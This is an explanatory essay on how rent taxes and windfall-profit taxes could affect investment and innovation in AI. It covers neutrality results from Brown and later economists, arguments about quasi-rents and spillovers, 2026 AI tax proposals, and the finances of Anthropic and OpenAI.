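# How Taxes on Rents and Windfall Profits Affect Investment and Innovation in AI

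## Which taxes and which profits are at issue

Taxes on rents and windfall profits fall on the part of a company's profit that exceeds what was needed to persuade investors to invest. Governments have mostly levied them on oil, gas and mining. In 2026 American politicians began to propose them for artificial intelligence, where a few companies may earn enormous profits if their systems come to do much of the work people are now paid to do. There is an old argument in public finance that such taxes do not affect investment, and an equally old one in the economics of innovation that they do. The question is hard to settle for AI because the companies are spending very large sums now in the hope of profits that have mostly not arrived.

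### Rent and what looks like it

Suppose a company puts $100 million into a project that pays out after one year. Investors who could earn 10 percent on something equally risky will fund it only if they expect at least $110 million back. The $10 million is the **normal return**, the minimum investors need to fund a project, including compensation for its risk. If the project brings in $150 million, the other $40 million is **rent**, which economists also call supernormal or excess profit. The investors would have funded the project without it.

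A **rent tax** is a standing tax that falls only on rent, here the $40 million, and investors know about it in advance. A **windfall tax** falls on unexpectedly large profits, and legislatures usually introduce it after the profits have appeared. Both might take the same amount from the same company, but they differ in how much an investor could have known about the tax when deciding whether to invest.

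Most business taxes fall on much more than rent. The table below applies four taxes to the project just described and to a less profitable one with receipts of $110 million. Profit here means receipts minus the $100 million outlay, $60 million of which is spent on computing.

| Tax | Taken from the project that brings in $110 million | Taken from the project that brings in $150 million |
|---|---|---|
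| 50% of rent | nothing | $20 million |
| 21% of all profit | $2.1 million | $10.5 million |
| 10% of revenue | $11 million | $15 million |
| 10% of computing costs | $6 million | $6 million |

The poorer project earns only just enough to satisfy its investors, so any tax it had to pay would stop it. The tax on revenue would leave them with $99 million, less than they put in. The case for the rent tax is that it takes nothing from the poorer project and more than any of the other taxes from the richer one.

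Research is seldom as predictable as this. Suppose instead that the $100 million investment has a one-in-four chance of returning $440 million and otherwise returns nothing. The average return is $110 million, exactly the normal return, so the project has no expected rent when the company decides whether to invest. Yet a company that succeeds will show $330 million above the normal return, which will look like a good target for a tax. That $330 million is a **quasi-rent**, profit that looks like rent once an investment has succeeded but that investors needed to expect before they would take the risk. A 50 percent tax on it, with no relief for failed attempts, leaves the winner with $275 million. The average attempt then returns less than $69 million, well below the $100 million invested, so nobody would start the project. A successful company's accounts do not show which kind of profit it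 has earned, because the failed attempts needed to judge the original risk are recorded in other companies' accounts or not recorded at all.

Economists use an **elasticity** to measure how much people respond to a tax. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by one percent. If a tax lowers the after-tax return on research by 10 percent and companies then do 5 percent less research, the elasticity of research with respect to its after-tax return is 0.5.

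### What people mean by an AI tax

Politicians and journalists use the phrase "AI tax" for almost any levy that touches the industry. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists ten taxes on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers who automate, and five general reforms such as a value-added tax or higher taxes on capital gains. Number 23, a windfall profits tax, is the only entry that specifically targets excess profit. Ramzanali doesn't recommend any particular option. Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur published another survey, *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), with Brookings the same month.

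The other AI-specific taxes mostly fall on something a company uses or sells. A compute tax falls on the computing power used to train or run a model, and a token tax falls on the units of data a model processes. Both work like the taxes in the lower rows of the table, since a company owes them whether or not it has made any money. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a compute tax discourages the training that improves models, and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A token tax, they argue, falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and its cost spreads through the economy where businesses use AI to produce other things. They also argue that a tax on a true windfall would not reduce the investment that produced it, although the tax may not raise significant revenue for years.

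That last claim depends on the word "true." Investors who have come to expect windfall taxes will allow for them, so the tax affects investment decisions made before it is imposed.

Objections to one of these taxes do not automatically apply to another. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag, 2026) warns that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad. That is an objection to taxing an input, and opposing a rent tax requires a separate argument. The practical difficulties differ too. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports the concern that nobody can say for certain what one token is, because software can divide and rearrange data at will. A rent tax avoids this problem because profits are fairly easy to count, but the tax authority must decide how much of the profit investors needed to make the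 investment worthwhile.

The bills and plans of 2026 mostly target inputs and sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, along with a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants a token tax that would fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, among other things, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would limit tax benefits for new data centers and add an excise tax. Virginia lawmakers have already approved what *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

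The proposal closest to a tax on rent is a September 2026 bill from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. It would create an "AI Horizon Fund" to pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). The fund would receive an initial $30 billion loan from Congress and the revenue from new taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI usage, and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The profits tax would be closer to a rent tax than to a windfall tax if Congress passed it before the profits arrived and fixed the formula in advance. The usage tax would still fall on companies that earn no rent. The bill had no co-sponsors when it was introduced, and Kelly's office gave Roll Call no estimate of what the taxes would raise. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has instead proposed a one-time tax that large AI companies would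 pay in their own shares.

Support comes from within the AI industry as well as from its critics. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that the inequality AI could cause would "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds". Roll Call reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", while Republican Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota feared that taxing AI development would slow it down or drive it elsewhere.

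### What the companies earn now

A tax on excess profit raises money only if there is profit to tax, and the leading developers have very little. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the figure for the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into shares rose in value as investors came to think Anthropic was worth more. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $693 million.

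In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to short-term computing capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) nonetheless calls the company profitable because of its cash flow, while Ramzanali lists it with OpenAI and xAI among developers that make no profit and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. For the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, which is near break-even and so still short of a normal return on the money investors have put in.

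Anthropic's cash flow looks slightly better than its profit. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that it had free cash flow (cash from operations less capital spending) of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026. Capital spending was only $482 million, which is very low for a company that depends on data centers. Anthropic has largely rented them. Partners such as Microsoft buy the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, and Anthropic pays to use them. It has begun to buy some chips itself, so its capital spending should rise. The rental contracts are a larger burden. Tully counts $630 billion of them, 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel, and by the time of the amended prospectus that Rijo describes, its total computing commitments had reached $895.4 billion.

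OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is much further from profit. It took in $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). Walker's *OpenAI faces financial pressure with stagnant revenue* (2026) collects newspaper reports of an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a forecast that the company would use up $45 billion of cash that year, and commitments of about $750 billion for computing through 2030. OpenAI expected revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and had told investors to expect three times as much in 2027, but its sales had hardly grown between September and the end of November.

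Much of what these developers spend becomes other companies' revenue. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17.2 billion in 2025, roughly half of its total spending, according to a Chinese-language summary of the audited accounts (赵, 2026, *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*). Ramzanali observes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia already profit from supplying AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. A tax on only the companies that train the leading models would therefore miss most of today's profit from AI. These totals don't show how much of that profit is rent and how much is a normal return on expensive buildings and chips.

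The suppliers are also among the investors. The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026, but AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that $15 billion came from large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon. Anthropic went public in November. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) gives the initial proceeds as $81.34 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. Grantham-Philips's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) values Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, at about $1.95 trillion. OpenAI, still private, was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first hoping for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

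### Profits that lie ahead

These valuations make sense only as bets on future profits. An investor who wants 10 percent a year and expects no growth would pay $1.75 trillion for a company that earned $175 billion in profit every year indefinitely. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, before subtracting any costs, is $68 billion. An investor who expects growth will accept smaller profits now, but the valuation is justified only if larger profits follow.

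A rough comparison shows how much investors are betting on profit above the normal return. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. According to Walker, the share sale eventually brought in another $91.6 billion, and a private sale alongside it $26 billion. Investors had thus supplied around $260 billion to a company with a market value of $1.75 trillion. The gap of nearly $1.5 trillion is what buyers of the shares were willing to pay for profits beyond a normal return on the money invested. Some of it may be rent, and some is surely quasi-rent, the reward for backing Anthropic when it might have failed, as other start-ups did.

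A rent tax on the developers would therefore have raised almost nothing in 2026, but it could still have mattered a great deal, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect after tax. If investors come to believe that governments will one day take half of the rent, they will pay less for shares now, and companies that finance themselves by selling shares will raise less from each one. A believable threat is enough to cause this, even if no legislature has passed a tax. Such beliefs can't change spending that is already committed, including about $441 billion in contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel. They can still affect spending on the next generation of data centers and the next research program, and economists disagree about that effect.

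One view is that a well-designed tax on rent is **neutral**, meaning that it doesn't change investment decisions, because it takes only profit that investors didn't need in order to invest. Critics reply that the large profits of successful innovators are mostly quasi-rents, which look like surplus once a project has succeeded but were needed to attract the investment. They argue that taxing these profits discourages the risky projects that produce inventions. Others hold that rivals competing for a very large prize already spend too much on winning it, so a tax that shrinks the prize would correct this overspending.

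## The case that a tax on pure profit leaves investment unchanged

The argument that a government could take half of a company's rent without changing what the company builds goes back to the American economist E. Cary Brown. In 1948 he described a tax that makes the government a silent partner in every investment. The government pays a fixed share of each cost when the company spends the money, and takes the same share of each receipt when the money comes in.

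### Brown's proof

Suppose a project costs I today and its later receipts are worth V today. Money due next year is worth less than money in hand, because investors could earn the normal return in the meantime. At a normal return of 10 percent, $143 million next year counts as $130 million now. An untaxed investor gains V − I, which is the project's rent, and should go ahead whenever that figure is above zero. Now let the government take a share t. The investor pays (1 − t)I and keeps (1 − t)V, so the gain becomes

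(1 − t)V − (1 − t)I = (1 − t)(V − I)

If the tax rate t is below 100 percent, 1 − t is positive, so multiplying a project's profit by it cannot turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. The same projects are therefore worth doing with the tax as without it.

Suppose a project costs $100 million, its receipts are worth $130 million and the tax rate is 50 percent. The company and the government each pay $50 million and receive $65 million, so each gains $15 million. The tax halves both the company's gain and the money it puts in, so its return per dollar is unchanged. If the receipts were worth only $90 million, each would lose $5 million, and the company would reject the project, as it would without the tax. If the receipts were worth exactly $100 million, the project would pay no net tax. Its **marginal effective tax rate**, the share of its return that a project loses to tax when it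 just breaks even, is zero.

The same reasoning applies to the size of an investment. A company will not spend another $50 million on a data center for extra receipts worth $45 million, with or without the tax. A 50% tax halves both the cost and the receipts, so the company would still be spending $25 million to get $22.5 million.

Brown's tax also leaves risky investments unchanged, which matters more for AI. The research project described earlier had a one-in-four chance of turning $100 million into $440 million, and a 50 percent tax without relief for failures would have stopped it. Under Brown's tax, the investors put up $50 million for a one-in-four chance of $220 million. Their average payoff is $55 million, exactly the 10 percent return they required. Supporters of rent taxes can therefore answer the complaint that the profits of successful AI companies are really quasi-rents. If the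 government has paid half the cost of the failures, it can take half the winnings without lowering investors' expected rate of return.

The algebra does not depend on the rate being 50 percent. *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design* (Boadway and Keen, 2009), a survey of how governments tax oil, gas and mining, concludes that a tax on true rent can go up to just below 100 percent without changing behavior. The revenue also lets a government rely less on other taxes, most of which discourage some activity.

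### Relief that comes later

Brown's tax requires the government to send money to companies that spend more than they earn. Under a 50 percent Brown tax, the American government would have had to cover half of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI was expected to use up in 2026, and few legislators would want to defend that payment.

In 1975 the economists Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed an alternative for natural resource projects. The company carries its costs forward and deducts them from later receipts, instead of getting a refund when it spends. The government adds interest to any costs not yet deducted, and the company pays tax only after its receipts have covered its costs plus the interest.

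In the example, the company spends $100 million now and receives $143 million in a year. With 10 percent interest, its deduction grows to $110 million. It owes $16.5 million in tax on the remaining $33 million. That tax is worth $15 million today, the same amount the government gained as a silent partner. The company would owe no tax on a project that brought in $110 million, because the project would earn only the normal return.

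Without the interest deduction, the tax can reduce investment. The project that brings in $110 million could deduct only $100 million and would owe $5 million in tax. Its investors would be left with $105 million, which is less than they needed, so they would not fund it.

The difficulty is choosing the interest rate. Garnaut and Clunies Ross (1979) accepted in *The Neutrality of the Resource Rent Tax* that their tax is strictly neutral only if the rate matches the return investors require from the project. Investors in a power station might require 8 percent and investors in an AI start-up 30 percent. The tax authority would therefore need to set a rate for every project, using information from companies that have a reason to exaggerate the return they need.

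Bond and Devereux (1995) showed in *On the design of a neutral business tax under uncertainty* that the authority does not need this information. If investors are certain that they will eventually get the relief, they will value a deferred deduction like a government bond, because it is just as safe. If safe bonds pay 4 percent, a company entitled to $50 million of relief today loses nothing by waiting a year for $52 million, however risky its research is. The risk affects the value of the company's receipts, which the government already shares. The authority can therefore use the same safe interest rate for the power station and the start-up.

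This works only if investors are certain to receive the value of their deductions. A company that closes before using all of them must get the remainder in cash, so the government still has to pay refunds to failed companies, which the carry-forward was meant to avoid. Boadway and Keen point out that if investors doubt the government will pay, the safe rate is too low to compensate them for waiting.

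Paying interest also removes the old problem of deciding how fast equipment loses its value for tax purposes. Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips and deducts half the cost in each of the next two years, with 10 percent interest on the undeducted balance. It deducts $60 million in the first year and $55 million in the second. If it instead deducts $10 million of the cost in the first year and $90 million in the second, the deductions with interest are $20 million and $99 million. Both schedules are worth $100 million today. Slower deductions earn enough extra interest to make up for the delay, so nobody has to know how long an AI chip will stay useful.

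There are several taxes of this kind. One falls on the cash that companies pay out to shareholders, less any new money the shareholders put in. Another, called an allowance for corporate equity, lets a company deduct a notional return on its shareholders' money as well as the interest on its debts. Bond and Devereux's follow-up, *Generalised R-based and S-based taxes under uncertainty*, contains the first proof that both remain neutral when returns are uncertain. So a government that wants a neutral tax can choose when it receives the revenue. The equity allowance brings in money sooner than Garnaut and Clunies Ross's version, because a company does not have to recover its whole investment before it starts to pay.

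### Rents from AI

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, apply this reasoning to AI in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). They ask how governments should raise money if machines come to do nearly all economically valuable work and wages can no longer support the tax system. They recommend taxing rents heavily wherever an authority can identify them, and argue that rates could approach 100 percent.

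The standard example is land. A tax on the value of a bare plot doesn't reduce the supply of land, because nobody made the land. An AI economy might have other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, and data sets that nobody can reproduce. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to monopoly profit and to the producers of computing hardware. If a chipmaker's profits exceed the normal return on everything it invested, a tax on the excess is, in theory, as harmless as a tax on land.

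Korinek and Lockwood are much less keen on taxing the normal return than on taxing pure profit. A tax on the yearly return to savings takes a larger share the longer people save. At 10 percent a year, $100 grows to $259 in ten years. If the government takes half of each year's return, the $100 grows to only $163, which is 37 percent less, and after twenty years the shortfall is 61 percent. A tax on consumption takes the same share whenever people spend, so it gives them no reason to spend sooner. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government could replace any tax on the normal return with a consumption tax and make some people better off and nobody worse off.

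Korinek and Lockwood object to compute taxes for the same reason. Companies can build more computing capacity if the return is high enough, so taxing that capacity leads them to build less. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax the AI services that people buy for their own use and exempt those that businesses use in production.

The objection has limits, some of which Korinek and Lockwood set out themselves. If evasion or administrative costs keep consumption taxes low, some tax on the normal return becomes worthwhile as a way to redistribute income. If the tax authority also cannot tell rent from the normal return and must tax both at one rate, the best rate is higher than for the normal return alone, because part of the tax falls on rent. In a more distant future, AI systems might own most capital and use its output for purposes that no consumption tax reaches. In that case, Korinek and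 Lockwood favor taxing capital directly each year at the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent.

Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School worries less about taxing capital. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he argues that lost investment would matter little in a world of such abundance, and that taxing the owners of AI might help people see the economic system as legitimate. His argument leaves the arithmetic of saving intact, but it weakens the case for insisting on a neutral tax, since a government might reasonably give up some investment to gain that legitimacy.

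In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik (2026) reach the same algebra as Brown using a different model. In their economy, one company sells AI that can replace some workers, while other workers help to build it. The company sets its price and its hiring to maximize profit. A profit tax at rate t leaves it with 1 − t of that profit, so the choices that maximize profit before the tax also maximize it after the tax. The company therefore sells the same amount of AI at any tax rate below 100 percent.

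A monopolist sells less than competing companies would, and a neutral tax doesn't correct that. At a tax rate of exactly 100 percent, the monopolist has no reason to prefer one level of output to another, and Jackson and Kanik simply assume that it then chooses the competitive level.

How much a profit tax can pay for depends on the market and on how far AI has advanced. If developers compete, they earn no profit in this model, and the money to compensate replaced workers has to come from the workers whose wages AI has raised. A monopolist does earn a taxable profit, but at first it is too small to cover the lost wages. Just after AI adoption begins, the lost wages grow in proportion to the improvement in AI, while the profit grows roughly with the square of that improvement and so starts out much smaller. In one of Jackson and Kanik's simulations, the monopolist's profit covers the lost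 wages only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as it was when adoption began. Before then, a government would also have to tax the workers who build AI.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, AI becomes more productive without anyone paying for research. The neutrality result therefore concerns how much AI a company sells once it has the technology, and Jackson and Kanik leave open whether the prospect of monopoly profit speeds up AI's development. Brown's proof does cover research spending, but only if the government shares the cost.

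### Conditions for neutrality

Brown's result is mathematical, so disagreement about it concerns whether an actual tax would meet its conditions. Six of these conditions matter for AI.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The government fully relieves losses | A company fails with unused deductions and gets no refund for them |
| Every cost is deductible, including founders' effort | Founders work for shares instead of a salary, so they have no wage to deduct |
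| The rate is constant and investors believe it will stay so | The company deducts its costs at 30 percent and then pays 50 percent on its receipts |
| The project has no better-taxed place to go | The company builds in another country where it keeps more of the rent |
| Good projects can always find finance | A company that relies on its own past profits has less left to invest after tax |
| The tax base contains only rent | The authority taxes revenue, or sets the normal return too low |

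Promising full relief for losses is expensive. Lund (2015), in *Optimal resource rent taxation when nations are credit constrained*, observes that many countries would be unable or unwilling to bear the risk of guaranteeing payouts to loss-making projects. The United States could borrow the money more easily than most, but the guarantee could still face political opposition.

For a tax on rent to leave investment unchanged, its rate must be the same for large and small profits, as well as from year to year. Suppose one project is sure to earn $30 million of rent, and another has an equal chance of earning $60 million or nothing. Both are worth $30 million on average. A 50 percent tax on rent above $40 million takes nothing from the safe project but $10 million from the risky one if it succeeds, which reduces the risky project's average value to $25 million. Boadway and Keen show that any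 tax whose rate rises with profit has this bias against risk. Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless suggest windfall taxes that apply once returns pass a threshold. These would be easier to administer but would give up part of the neutrality they argue for.

The comparison between AI and mining is weakest on location. A gold deposit can be mined only where it lies, but a software company can move its research headquarters, an example Boadway and Keen use. Such a company looks at the **average effective tax rate**, the share of a rent-earning project's return that is lost to tax. It might decline a project that leaves it $15 million in one country because the same work could leave it $20 million elsewhere. Brown's proof doesn't cover that choice, because it compares only investing with not investing.

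Raising money is a problem mainly when tax relief comes late. Under Brown's tax, the government pays half of the $100 million cost at the start, so the company has to raise only $50 million. If the company has to carry its costs forward instead, it must raise the full $100 million. In the running example, a founder with no money would sell 77 percent of the company under Brown's tax, the same share as with no tax, but 87 percent with the carry-forward. The founder's stake is worth $15 million under either tax, but outside investors may hesitate to back someone who will own so little of the company.

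The last condition, a base that contains only rent, is especially hard to meet when the rent crosses a border. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that in Britain, most of the lasting surplus from automation would go to the owners of AI's intellectual property. British companies would pay those owners license fees and deduct the fees from their taxable profits, so ordinary corporate tax would miss almost all of the rent. The study therefore favors a levy on AI revenue, or a tax on the rent as it leaves the country. Revenue is harder to shift abroad than profit, but a levy on it isn't neutral, because neutrality would require Britain to contribute to the cost of training models in California.

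These failures matter more at higher tax rates. Suppose a founder's unpaid work is worth $2 million, and the tax authority doesn't count it as a cost. At a 50 percent tax rate, a project with $30 million of measured rent still goes ahead because it leaves the founder $15 million. A project with $3 million of measured rent would have gone ahead untaxed, but the tax leaves only $1.5 million, so it doesn't start. At 95 percent, the larger project also leaves only $1.5 million and doesn't start either.

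## The case that taxing large successes discourages invention

Brown's proof concerns whether a tax would change the decision to invest in a single project. People who think taxing large profits discourages invention look at everyone who tried to invent something, including those who failed, and conclude that the winners' profits are mostly quasi-rents.

### Ten attempts and one success

Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million trying to build a new kind of AI system, and each has a one-in-ten chance of success. Nine earn nothing and one earns $1 billion. Assume for simplicity that investors only need to break even on average. Together the companies spend $1 billion and receive $1 billion, so as a group they earn no rent. Yet the winner reports a profit of $900 million on an investment of $100 million.

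Competition tends to produce this result. If ten attempts usually brought in $1.5 billion, more companies would try. They would bid up researchers' pay and compete for the same customers until an average attempt earned only the normal return. Economists call this free entry, and it implies that the winners' gains just cover the losers' losses.

Suppose ten companies each spend $100 million on a one-in-ten chance of earning $1 billion, and one succeeds. A 50 percent tax on the winner's $900 million profit would take $450 million and leave $550 million. A one-in-ten chance of $550 million is worth only $55 million, so the next ten companies would not spend $100 million each to try. Investors would back such an attempt only if success would bring in at least $1.9 billion. A neutral tax would also refund half of each loss, paying $50 million to each of the nine failures. These refunds would equal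 the $450 million collected from the winner, so the tax would raise nothing. The ten attempts together earned no rent, so in this example a tax on winners alone takes all its revenue from the normal return.

Watson and Muresianu argue in *Supernormal Returns* that taxing large successes discourages invention, and they use biotechnology as one example. They add that venture capitalists would not take a founder seriously who promised them only the return on a government bond. They wrote the paper for the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes on business.

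Official estimates can also leave out failures. Economists at the U.S. Treasury omitted companies that were losing money when they estimated that the normal return made up only 25 percent of the return to corporate capital from 2003 to 2013, down from 40 percent in the previous decade. Their estimate seems to leave a great deal of profit that could be taxed without harm. Watson and Muresianu prefer an estimate that includes loss-making companies and unincorporated businesses, and subtracts interest and local taxes. In that estimate, the normal share averaged 74 percent between 1968 and 2007. The two estimates cover different years and differ in several other ways, so the gap between them doesn't show how much leaving out failures matters.

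Watson and Muresianu also find that profits above the normal return are most common in research-heavy industries, such as information technology and chemicals. They read this as a sign of quasi-rents. It could equally mean that technology companies face little competition, and Watson and Muresianu accept that profits from market power respond least to taxes.

The free-entry argument also doesn't cover companies with better odds than their rivals. Suppose better data or more loyal customers give one company a two-in-ten chance of earning $1 billion. Its attempt is worth $200 million before tax and $110 million after the tax on winners, so it goes ahead, and part of its profit really is rent. The leading AI developers may be in this position, since few newcomers could sign computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But many of their investors bought in when success was much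 less certain.

### What founders cannot deduct

Refunds to the nine failures would solve the problem if money were the only cost. But founders also put in unpaid work, which Watson and Muresianu call "sweat equity" and which Brown's tax does not relieve. If that work is worth E, a project with money costs I and receipts V is worth starting only if

(1 − t)(V − I) > E

The project must therefore make a profit of E/(1 − t), where E is the value of the founder's work and t is the tax rate. This is twice the value of the work at a tax rate of 50 percent and ten times its value at 90 percent.

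A tax on profit discourages founders less when what they give up is a salary, because the government would have taxed the salary too. A founder who leaves a job paying $1 million, taxed at 40 percent, gives up $600,000. If the start-up's profit is also taxed at 40 percent in total, the tax takes the same share of both options and doesn't affect the choice between them. It discourages the founder only to the extent that profit is taxed at a higher rate than salary. A rent tax near 100 percent, which Korinek and Lockwood consider possible, would be far higher than any tax on salaries.

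Founders also can't spread their risk across hundreds of companies as investors can. Charles Jones's *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (2022) cites Robert Hall and Susan Woodward's study of American companies backed by venture capital between 1987 and 2008. Nearly three quarters of the founders received nothing, while a few received more than $1 billion. Hall and Woodward calculated that this gamble was worth only slightly more than nothing to a founder with a fairly ordinary dislike of risk. A tax on the few big payoffs could easily make the gamble not worth taking.

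Alexander Bell and colleagues, whose work Jones also discusses, draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of lottery. A top tax rate affects only inventors who have already become rich, and an extra dollar matters little to them. Someone willing to gamble on a small chance of $1 billion would probably do so for $500 million. They also find that knowing other inventors has an important influence on who becomes one. Their argument is a good one for career choices, but it is much weaker for the investors in the ten companies, who can put their money elsewhere if the average return is too low.

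### Benefits that innovators do not keep

If a tax prevents an invention, consumers usually lose more than the inventor does. William Nordhaus of Yale University estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2 percent of the social value of their innovations since 1948. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, through lower prices and better products.

If an invention worth $100 to society earns the innovator $2.20, a 50 percent tax on this profit raises $1.10. If the tax prevents the invention, everyone else loses $97.80. The tax therefore costs the public more than it raises if it prevents more than about one in 90 inventions of average value.

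That calculation probably overstates the danger. A tax first stops barely profitable projects, which may also be worth less than average to other people. By Nordhaus's figure, innovators also produced a great deal even though they kept very little. AI may also differ from the historical pattern. Investors value Anthropic at nearly $1.5 trillion more than they have put into it. If that were 2.2 percent of the total benefit, the total would be almost $70 trillion. More likely, investors expect AI companies to keep a larger share than earlier innovators did, in which case the public would lose less from a prevented invention for each dollar of tax.

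In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University and Lawrence Summers of Harvard estimate the value of research across the whole economy instead of for particular inventions. They imagine that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects. Every later advance arrives a year late, so in every future year income per person is 1.8 percent lower than it would have been. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent loss is worth 36 percent of one year's national income. The research would have cost 2.7 percent of that income, which works out to $13.30 of benefit for each dollar spent.

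The method counts failed projects as costs and leaves out profit that one company takes from another. Its main weakness is the assumption that research causes all productivity growth. When Jones and Summers allow for long delays, or for the machines and buildings that new ideas require, the benefit falls to about $5 per dollar spent on research. Corrections for better health and for errors in measuring inflation can raise it to $10 or even $20.

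These figures are averages, but a tax affects marginal projects, those barely worth funding. Jones and Summers argue that marginal projects may not differ much from the average, because nobody can tell in advance which projects will turn out well. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted which ones later made money.

### The best tax rate when ideas spread

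The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked what such spillovers mean for the top income tax rate. Earlier calculations assumed that when high earners work less, they bear most of the loss themselves. In Jones's model, some high earners are entrepreneurs whose ideas make everyone more productive. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same idea as the first, so a few people can have a large effect on national income.

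In the central case, Jones assumes that the elasticity of effort with respect to the share of income people keep is 0.2. If the government cuts the top tax rate from 75 to 50 percent, high earners keep twice as much of each extra dollar and put in 15 percent more effort. The additional ideas eventually raise national income by 7 percent, while the government loses revenue equal to 2.5 percent of national income. If the government had been giving that revenue to the 90 percent of people outside the top group, they would lose about 2.8 percent of their income but eventually gain 7 percent, so they would be better off even without a tax cut of their own.

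The best rate depends on the government's aim. The table gives Jones's results for the central case, where a negative rate is a subsidy.

| What the government wants to maximize | Best top rate without the effect of ideas | Best top rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 91% | 65% |
| Workers' welfare | 76% | 9% |
| Everyone's welfare | 77% | 12% |
| Everyone's welfare, if the tax cuts high earners' own spending more | 46% | −17% |

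Jones emphasizes the fall in the best tax rate from 91 percent to 9 percent, but that comparison changes both the government's aim and the role of ideas. If the aim is workers' welfare in both cases, the best rate still falls from 76 percent to 9 percent.

The 9 percent figure depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If ideas matter only a quarter as much as in the central case, the best rate for workers is 57 percent, and if they matter twice as much, it is −43 percent. Halving the elasticity to 0.1 raises the best rate from 9 to 50 percent. Jones treats all these values as plausible and says that the aim was to show that the effect matters, not to find the right tax rate.

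History doesn't obviously support low tax rates. The top American income tax rate exceeded 90 percent during much of the 1950s and early 1960s, when the economy grew unusually fast. Jones replies that the government was also investing heavily in basic research at the time, and that growth might have been even faster with lower taxes. His model also covers only the long run. Redistribution helps people immediately, while the loss of ideas builds up slowly, so Jones expects that including the years before then would make the best tax rate higher.

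Jones studied a tax on personal earnings, and the result depends on entrepreneurs being unable to deduct their own effort. The result therefore applies to a rent tax on companies mainly when those companies rely heavily on unpaid effort. Many start-ups do in their first years, but this is much less true of Anthropic or OpenAI, which spend most of their money on computing and salaries. Jones also acknowledges that the best tax rate is higher if some people earn high incomes by capturing wealth that others created.

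### Objections to AI taxes in 2026

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has applied the spillover argument to AI. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) had already used Jones and Summers's estimate to argue that one company may bear the cost of an innovation that benefits many.

In *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, published in June 2026, ITIF opposes taxes on tokens, computing and automation because companies that used more AI would pay more tax. It expects small companies to suffer most, since they are less able to absorb the cost. But it describes possible changes to taxes on corporate profits and capital gains as "real policy debates", and asks only that corporate taxes treat all industries and technologies alike. That condition would allow a rent tax on every industry but not a tax on the excess profits of AI companies alone, like the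 one in Senator Kelly's bill.

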